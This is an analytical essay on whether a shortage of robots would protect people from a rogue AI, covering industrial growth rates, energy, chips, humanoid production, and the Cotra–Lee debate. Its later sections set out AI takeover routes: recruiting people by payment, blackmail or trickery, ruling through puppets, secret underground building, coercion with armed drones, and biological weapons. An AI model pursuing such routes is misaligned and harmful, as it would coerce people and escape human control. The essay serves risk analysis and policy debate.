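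Fruit flies show that a complicated, mobile thing with a brain can reproduce in days, but not that a set of machines able to make the furnaces, chips and cranes an economy needs could double as fast. Flies eat food that other organisms have made, while an industrial network would have to dig up and refine its own materials. Flies also make only more flies, and as the note acknowledges, nobody can send them instructions to build something else.

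Biology doesn't set a firm upper limit either. A LessWrong reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so engineers might do better.

In a second calculation in the note, Forethought tests whether the Earth would run out of room first. It assumes that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and would need 100 watts each, as a human body does. That would support 100 trillion robots. At most 100,000 humanoids existed in 2025, so the number could grow at least a billionfold. Learning over that much growth would cut the doubling time to a few days at the slow end of the range, and to less than a second at the fast end. Factories couldn't double the number of robots in less than a second, so the learning curves can't hold over such a large increase, which is far beyond the growth they are based on.

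An engineer who read Binder's series estimated a doubling time of about five weeks if all the equipment were five times smaller. A machine a fifth of the size can often finish a part five times as fast, though he notes that this isn't true of ovens and electric motors. The small machines would later have to build full-sized ones. His estimate is a rough calculation for a machine shop, and nobody has built such a system.

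### Energy and materials

Solar panels in large plants today take about a year to collect as much energy as it took to make them. A LessWrong reader argued that this energy payback time limits how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. If all the panels' energy went into making more panels, a one-year payback would mean a doubling time of ln 2 × 1 year, or about eight months. The whole factory would take longer to double because its other machines need energy too.

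Another reader replied that no physical law fixes the payback time at a year, since duckweed also runs on sunlight and can double in a few days. The payback-time objection still holds for today's panels. It is compatible with Forethought's first doubling taking about a year, but rules out doubling in weeks without much better panels.

Binder has since tried to design such panels. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls his work the only public example its authors could think of that combines this kind of engineering study with explicit assumptions about AI. His panels are very thin and need to last only a year. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. When he includes the factories that make the equipment, the solar grid could double in a little over two weeks. The design depends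 on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and it doesn't cover chips or robots, which have longer supply chains.

Growth would be slower with energy technology closer to today's. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy running on solar panels and four hours of battery storage would double in about 18 months, compared with 11 months for one running on fossil fuels. Neither figure allows for building delays. A reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More batteries would slow growth further. Building an economy four times today's size with fossil fuels would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

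Metals look like a smaller problem. Copper shows the clearest decline in ore quality, from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Doubling the economy's stock of buildings and machines would require mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that even in an economy five times today's size, mining a tonne of copper would need only twice as much equipment. Mining is a small part of the economy, so this barely changes the growth rate. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

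Rarer metals could be a bigger problem. A reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though manufacturers would use less as prices rose. Strong motor magnets need dysprosium to withstand heat, but it makes up only a small share of rare-earth ores, so miners would have to dig up a great deal of other material to get enough.

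The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for getting around a resource shortage. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses research on Britain's growth after 1750, when population and capital grew quickly. This should have made land scarcer and driven up rents, but rents stayed almost flat because coal had replaced much of what land used to supply, such as fuel. Land had still been a real limit on the economy until people found a substitute.

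The supply of sunlight eventually limits growth on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. That is between 11 and 12 doublings, so an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the limit in about 12 years. The limit is too far away to protect people during the early doublings.

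### Chips and tasks that robots can't do

Robots need computing power, and some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip factories would be the main obstacle. Advanced chips depend on extremely complex machines that take a long time to build. Binder replied that chip factories are a small share of all the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more factories. He admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and that his tables might hide a shortage within a larger sector. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and that older types would be much easier.

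The amount of computing that an AI worker needs matters more. Binder uses a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, which implies that one $425,000 server can replace about 130 workers, but he notes that the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. His test with tenfold costs covers only part of that range. If an AI worker needed a hundred times as much computing as that estimate, the server would replace little more than one person, and at a wage of $70,000 it would take nearly five years to pay for itself. Computing costs tend to fall quickly, so this would probably delay growth for some years rather than prevent it.

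Machines might also fail to master a few essential jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a chain of essential tasks, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Binder accepts this but thinks production could grow a great deal before reaching that limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, and everyone moved to that task, production could grow 20-fold, or just over four doublings, before workers ran short.

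The 20-fold figure assumes that people can move freely between jobs. An accountant can't replace an electrician without training, although AI instructions might help. The difficult jobs might also be concentrated in repair, where a delay can stop a whole plant. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of the work even if human-level AI controlled them. Most of that work is routing loose cables and working by feel in places that nobody can see into.

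### Permits and demand

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes regulation among nine arguments against very fast growth. In Binder's model, slow permits alone would not prevent such growth. If every building took two years to come into use, the doubling time would lengthen from about 11 months to 17. An outright ban would slow growth much more.

Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any state or country that allowed robots would soon become much richer and stronger than the others. If two equal countries had automated economies, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have twice the production after two years. This is a strong incentive, but governments have sometimes held back technologies despite the disadvantages, and his tables can't be used to predict what they would choose. The person who reposted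 Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

A reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Ordinary demand could therefore support three or four doublings, each taking about 20 months if people consumed half of what the economy made. Growth beyond that would need some other purpose, such as an arms race between governments or an AI system outside human control that wanted more factories for its own ends. Others raised both possibilities in reply to the reader.

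## Whether the shortage of robots protects people, and for how long

The argument that the shortage of robots protects people has four premises:

1. Holding power against people's will, or living without people, takes physical work.
2. Machines cannot yet do enough of that work.
3. The shortfall will last.
4. People could use that time to refuse work or to retake control.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued for much of this in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that controlling the world takes "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth", and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. The argument fails if any of its premises is false.

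### Living without people and ruling them

How much physical work an AI needs depends on its aims, and the most demanding aim is to live without people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes AI systems and supporting machines that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if everyone suddenly died. To keep running, they would have to maintain and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power stations. To grow, they might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. After that they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres and power stations. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 5* adds machine tools, dies, roads and bridges to the list.

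Cotra points out that AI systems would need to reach this stage before killing everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. To cause human extinction, an AI would therefore, almost by definition, need machines to do physical work, unless it didn't mind dying. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* acknowledges that an AI could kill everyone and itself without any robots.

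An AI would need far fewer robots to rule people than to survive without them. The same essay notes that an AI could enslave people instead of killing them, and Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world securely while people still did key physical jobs. Frightened or well-paid people could maintain the power stations, for example. Every human ruler has depended on other people's labour, and many have still been very hard to remove. The shortage of robots therefore protects people much better against extinction than against domination.

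### How many people AI still needs

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes testing how well machines can operate without people by asking how far an industry's output would fall if nobody could work in it. In every major industry, the answer has always been 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters raise a farm's yield enormously, but they would stand idle without people.

She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the fall is first less than 100%. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have reached it unnoticed, since nobody would hand a laboratory over to AI agents that could barely run it. AI production, which includes chip factories, their suppliers and power stations, is further from adequacy. So the premise that machines cannot yet do enough of the work seems to hold for now.

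But the test can't show gradual change, because output would fall by 100% whether an industry depended on a billion people or on ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee discuss a finer measure, the number of people an AI population still depends on. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain that produces AI and count the people in it whom machines can't replace. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep the current AI population going. Lee also mentions tens of millions, but he isn't sure the number is below hundreds of millions.

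The count would include miners and chip engineers, as well as the electricians, utility crews and air-conditioning technicians who, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) describes, work constantly to keep data centres and power grids running.

The number of people an AI would have to keep at work could be more informative than the number of robots, and it is directly relevant to the argument that a shortage of robots protects people. Adding fifty million robot vacuum cleaners would not change it. A machine that let a chip factory run without its night shift would lower it, even if the machine was bolted to the floor and no trade body classed it as a robot. A robot fleet that needed many mechanics would keep it high.

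Cotra is most concerned about the number of people an AI needs falling to thousands or hundreds, because it might then get by with a few people who had been coerced or had joined it willingly. The table divides the world's 3.6 billion workers by each of the sizes she mentions, using 30 million for "tens of millions".

| People the AI still needs | Share of the world's workers |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 120 |
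| 1 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3.6 million |

An AI that needed 30 million workers would need the cooperation of something like a medium-sized country, while a small cult might be enough for one that needed 1,000. This assumes that almost anyone could do the work. If the AI needed 1,000 particular engineers in Taiwan, finding willing people elsewhere would not help it much.

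Nobody has made this count, and it would be difficult because the answer depends on how large an AI population people have in mind, and on whether it only has to keep running for a month or has to grow for decades. Cotra expects a period when people still do a few scattered tasks and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. A headcount would matter most during that period, but it would also be least certain then.

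### Why Cotra and Lee disagree about the timing

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects AI research to speed up first. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that a few years from now AI systems will contribute more to AI research than people do, and that about a year later human researchers will only slow the work down. Those systems could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating the production of AI would then mainly require building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them.

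Lee's caution comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate he visited Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. As far as he can tell, they needed no major breakthrough in hardware, yet they still aren't everywhere. He drew a similar lesson from self-driving cars. By his account, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

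Cotra and Lee disagree first about whether humanoids are of little use because of their bodies or their software. Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make the existing humanoids useful almost at once. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also fall well short, especially their hands. The Unitree G1's failures at light housework came mainly from its software, which supports Cotra's view, but they are weak evidence about how humanoids would do at heavy repair work in cramped spaces.

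They disagree less about robot hands than they seem to, because Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

He is at least as worried about the robots' durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He concedes that an AI needing only a thousand such robots could keep repairing or replacing them.

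A much larger fleet of fragile robots would run short of spare parts before it ran short of labour. If 100 million robots each wore out one joint a week, and each repair took another robot eight hours, about 5 million robots working around the clock could do all the repairs. But the repairs would use up 5.2 billion joints a year, while building 10 million new humanoids with 30 joints each would take only 300 million. If each robot wore out one joint a year instead, the fleet would need 100 million spares a year, which seems manageable. Robot makers publish too little about breakdowns for outsiders to know which failure rate is more realistic.

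Another disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this know-how, because demand for chips exceeds supply and this makes automation profitable. Cotra adds that a very capable AI could work out much of the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee doubts that automation would raise output much, because he suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and mainly need people to fix machines.

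Lee's thought experiment is harsher than the situation an AI would face, because the AI would have had years to watch the workers before it did without them, and the chips already in its data centres would keep running while it learned. But learning by experiment in a factory takes time. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a general version of this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* A system that has to learn from failures in the real world must wait for them to happen, and people may be reluctant to be experimented on. An AI that had already taken over could ignore their reluctance, but it would still have to wait for the failures.

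The last 1% of tasks may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with cheap, specialised machines and pay someone to do the rest, such as placing a box of parts next to a robot arm or unloading a driverless truck. These remaining tasks would be spread all over the world, some of them up telephone poles or in crawl spaces. If an AI needs ore from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. One percent of the world's jobs is roughly 36 million, which happens to be close to Cotra's guess for the number of people AI needs today.

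Cotra asked whether thousands of people might be enough to fill the gaps left by millions of robots, and Lee said no. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs at about the same time, just as language models learned conversation, essay writing and programming together from one broad set of training data. That depends on robots transferring skills to unfamiliar places and objects, which they still do badly. If they don't get much better at it, the scattered human helpers Lee describes will be necessary for a long time.

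Lee and Cotra both named evidence that would change their minds. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would watch robot hands, humanoid production and the share of tasks that machines do in chip and power production.

Since then, humanoid shipments have risen quickly, but the evidence on Lee's other three signs is mixed or missing. Lee would also take rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids as a sign that people would remain essential, while Cotra thinks specialised machines alone could greatly reduce the headcount.

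### When a humanoid fleet could reach 100 million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. One check on this estimate is Denain and Rivière's production forecast, whose plausible range goes up to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if capable robots set off a rush of investment at the end of 2027.

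The table shows when the fleet would reach 100 million from that starting point. It leaves out the roughly 7.5 million humanoids that factories would already have made. Including them would bring the earliest date forward by little more than a month.

| Output after 2030 | Robots last 5 years | Robots last 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 million a year | Never | End of 2040 |
| Doubles every two years | Spring 2035 | Spring 2035 |
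| Doubles every year | End of 2033 | End of 2033 |

With flat output, the fleet would level off at 50 million if robots lasted five years and at exactly 100 million if they lasted ten. For output that doubles every year,

fleet after t years = (10 million ÷ ln 2) × (2^t − 1)

which gives 101 million after three years. Working life makes no difference in the growing cases, since the fleet reaches 100 million before any of the robots is five years old.

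If the prototype that Lee describes arrived at the end of 2027, his range would put a fleet of at least 100 million robots between the end of 2037 and the end of 2047. With flat output and long-lasting robots, the fleet would reach 100 million in 13 years, which is within his range. If output doubled every year, the fleet would reach that size in only six years and a billion robots in early 2037, a little over nine years after the prototype.

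Lee's estimate therefore implies that growth will slow well before robots are common. This is reasonable, because three more doublings after 2030 would take output to 80 million humanoids a year, far more than reducer makers could supply without an enormous expansion.

The starting date is at least as uncertain as the growth rate. No robot in 2026 has the abilities that would set off the investment rush Lee describes. If the rush began at the end of 2029, all the dates in the table would be about two years later. The earliest would be the end of 2035, only weeks before Cotra's ten years end.

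However, an AI might need far fewer than 100 million robots. If each robot worked the hours of four full-time employees, 100 million robots would supply the labour of 400 million people, or 11% of the world's workers. At the same rate, the 7.5 million or so humanoids that would exist at the end of 2030 in the favourable case could match the hours of 30 million people. The shortage of robot hours could therefore end quite early, but an AI would still need robots that could do all the different jobs in all the right places.

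### Getting work done without robots

An AI could also get physical work done by directing people. Forethought expects this to become widespread before fully automated factories do, because it needs only better software. Manual workers might carry phones or other sensors that let an AI watch what they do, advise them as they work and coordinate large projects.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

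| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | About 3 times |
| More manual workers | About 2 times |
| All three together | About 10 times |

The factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down. The estimated gain in workers' productivity comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. Top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The last doubling would come from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI had taken over their old ones. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* makes the same distinction between work that people can do remotely and work that needs a physical body on site.

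The tenfold figure is probably too high for the short term. Top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and AI advice doesn't provide equipment. Twice as many manual workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much.

But even a smaller gain would weaken the protection people get from the shortage of robots. The first two factors together raise output per worker sixfold, so work that now takes 30 million people would take 5 million, with no new robots. AI direction would also make workers easier to replace, because an AI could guide a novice through a skilled job. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he doubts people would put up with it.

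An AI acting against people's interests would have to find human workers without raising suspicion. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that they expect an AI to pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask for help. They compare it with crime bosses who run their empires from prison. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many users demanded its return, although the model had not been trying to recruit anyone. Another AI system unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

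These cases show that AI systems can attract followers and crowds, but turning up for a parade is much easier than spending years maintaining a power grid. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems wouldn't need to be much cleverer than people to defeat them, because AI systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

Replying in Understanding AI, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, trying to build an army. In most rich countries it would need permits for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports. Small secret workshops could make light weapons, but Lee thinks a global war would also need heavy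 equipment from larger sites.

The likelihood that people would notice suspicious factories is a good argument against a secret robot army, but it doesn't apply to robots that companies build openly for customers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to put AI in charge of robot fleets voluntarily. They add that the longer it takes for AI to become very intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to take over.

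Some machines already give instructions to people. One of Lee's readers imagined an AI taking over an Amazon warehouse and being able to send any product anywhere, because the staff pack whatever the system tells them to. The reader also suggested that an AI in control of Google Maps could cause traffic jams or keep people away from polling stations. Lee found the examples interesting but couldn't see how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to control of the world. The examples are more convincing as ways to disrupt a country or influence an election.

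The shortage of robots protects people less well against armed drones. Most still have human pilots, but an AI wouldn't have to build or steal them if governments gave it control. Governments would have a strong reason to do so if their rivals were doing the same. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a later stage when every country relies entirely on an automated military, and says AI systems could then take over easily if they wanted to.

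Governments may be more careful about giving AI control of some weapons than of others. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, they are unlikely to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear forces are conservative and afraid of hacking. Drones are cheap and numerous, and armies have an immediate reason to fly them without a radio link to a pilot, because the link can be jammed.

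An AI, or a small group using one, could also guard mines and power stations with armed drones and force people to do the maintenance. This would take far fewer machines than a self-sufficient AI would need, and the machines wouldn't need hands. The AI would still depend on crews to load and launch the drones, but a few loyal crews are much easier to find than 30 million loyal workers.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not need robots at all. They suggest that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. One proposed route is to design microscopic machines that copy themselves and order the DNA for them from commercial suppliers. Cotra also thinks AI systems might become self-sufficient without ever scaling up humanoids, by directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines.

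In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee identifies AI's power over the physical world as one of three key steps in the book's argument. He accepts that a sufficiently clever AI would probably work something out eventually, but thinks it might take decades.

His main objection is that new technology needs physical tests. A million AI systems could design a rocket quickly, he writes in Understanding AI, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and a simulation could be wrong if a supplier gave inaccurate specifications for one part. A reader replied that engineers build new skyscrapers correctly the first time, without prototypes. But those engineers rely on long experience with steel and concrete, and nobody has comparable experience with machines that copy themselves. An AI could probably greatly reduce the number of tests, but nobody can yet estimate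 how many it would still need.

A laboratory could also help an AI kill people while it still depends on them. A deadly virus would leave no one to repair the power grid. The biological route removes the need for robots only if the new organisms or machines can also make chips and electricity, or replace them, and designing those is much harder than designing a weapon.

### Whether people could use the time

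The last premise is that people would use their advantage while they had it. They could cut off power to data centres, refuse to maintain them or stop supplying parts. To do this they would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and accept the consequences.

An AI that built its own industry might be easy to notice. The essay on robotic infrastructure assumes that other countries would see ordinary robot factories and attack before the AI finished them. In its scenario, the AI therefore first takes over one country secretly, rules through human puppets and builds underground. The essay estimates that the building might take about a year, which seems very short for an industry it expects to become comparable in size to the world economy.

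A buildup of robots would be much harder to notice if it came from ordinary investment. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as quickly as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Each step would look like a normal business decision, and there would be good reasons to welcome it. The Fortune commentary, for example, recommends AI for the physical world as a way to repair America's neglected infrastructure.

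People might also struggle to agree on a response. One of Lee's readers predicted that people would forget their political differences as soon as anyone suspected that an AI was acting against them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He thinks the system will keep people around to do the work only "for now", and that AI will be extremely persuasive. He quotes a warning that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to coordinate and resist. There is little evidence for any of these predictions, because people have never faced this situation.

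Refusing work would hurt people because they depend on machines too. Cotra estimates that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery. If AI systems ran the tractors, the grid and the delivery network, shutting down the AI could cause a famine. People would therefore have the most freedom to act early, while they could still run this equipment without AI, but the danger would also seem least urgent then.

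Lee proposes deliberately preserving the shortage where it matters, by keeping AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure. One reader objected that this would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of AI and robots, and preferred to make AI systems share human goals. The two approaches can be combined, but the objection is fair, and the economic loss will grow as robots become more useful.

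His readers also proposed limits on robots. One suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain themselves and other robots. Another preferred requiring a person on site to control every repair robot, with up to ten robots per operator.

The rule of ten would be a very small burden today because, by the earlier estimate, one helper can look after only about eight robots if they succeed 99% of the time. At 99.9%, one helper could look after about 83, so the rule would require about eight times as many people as the work does, and companies would have a strong reason to evade it.

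The choice between these proposals probably depends on which is easier to enforce. The reader who wanted the ban pointed out that inspectors could test whether a robot's hands are as skilful as a person's more easily than they could tell whether it has a wireless internet connection. Any such rule would have to apply worldwide, and a country that ignored it would gain a cheaper workforce and a military advantage.
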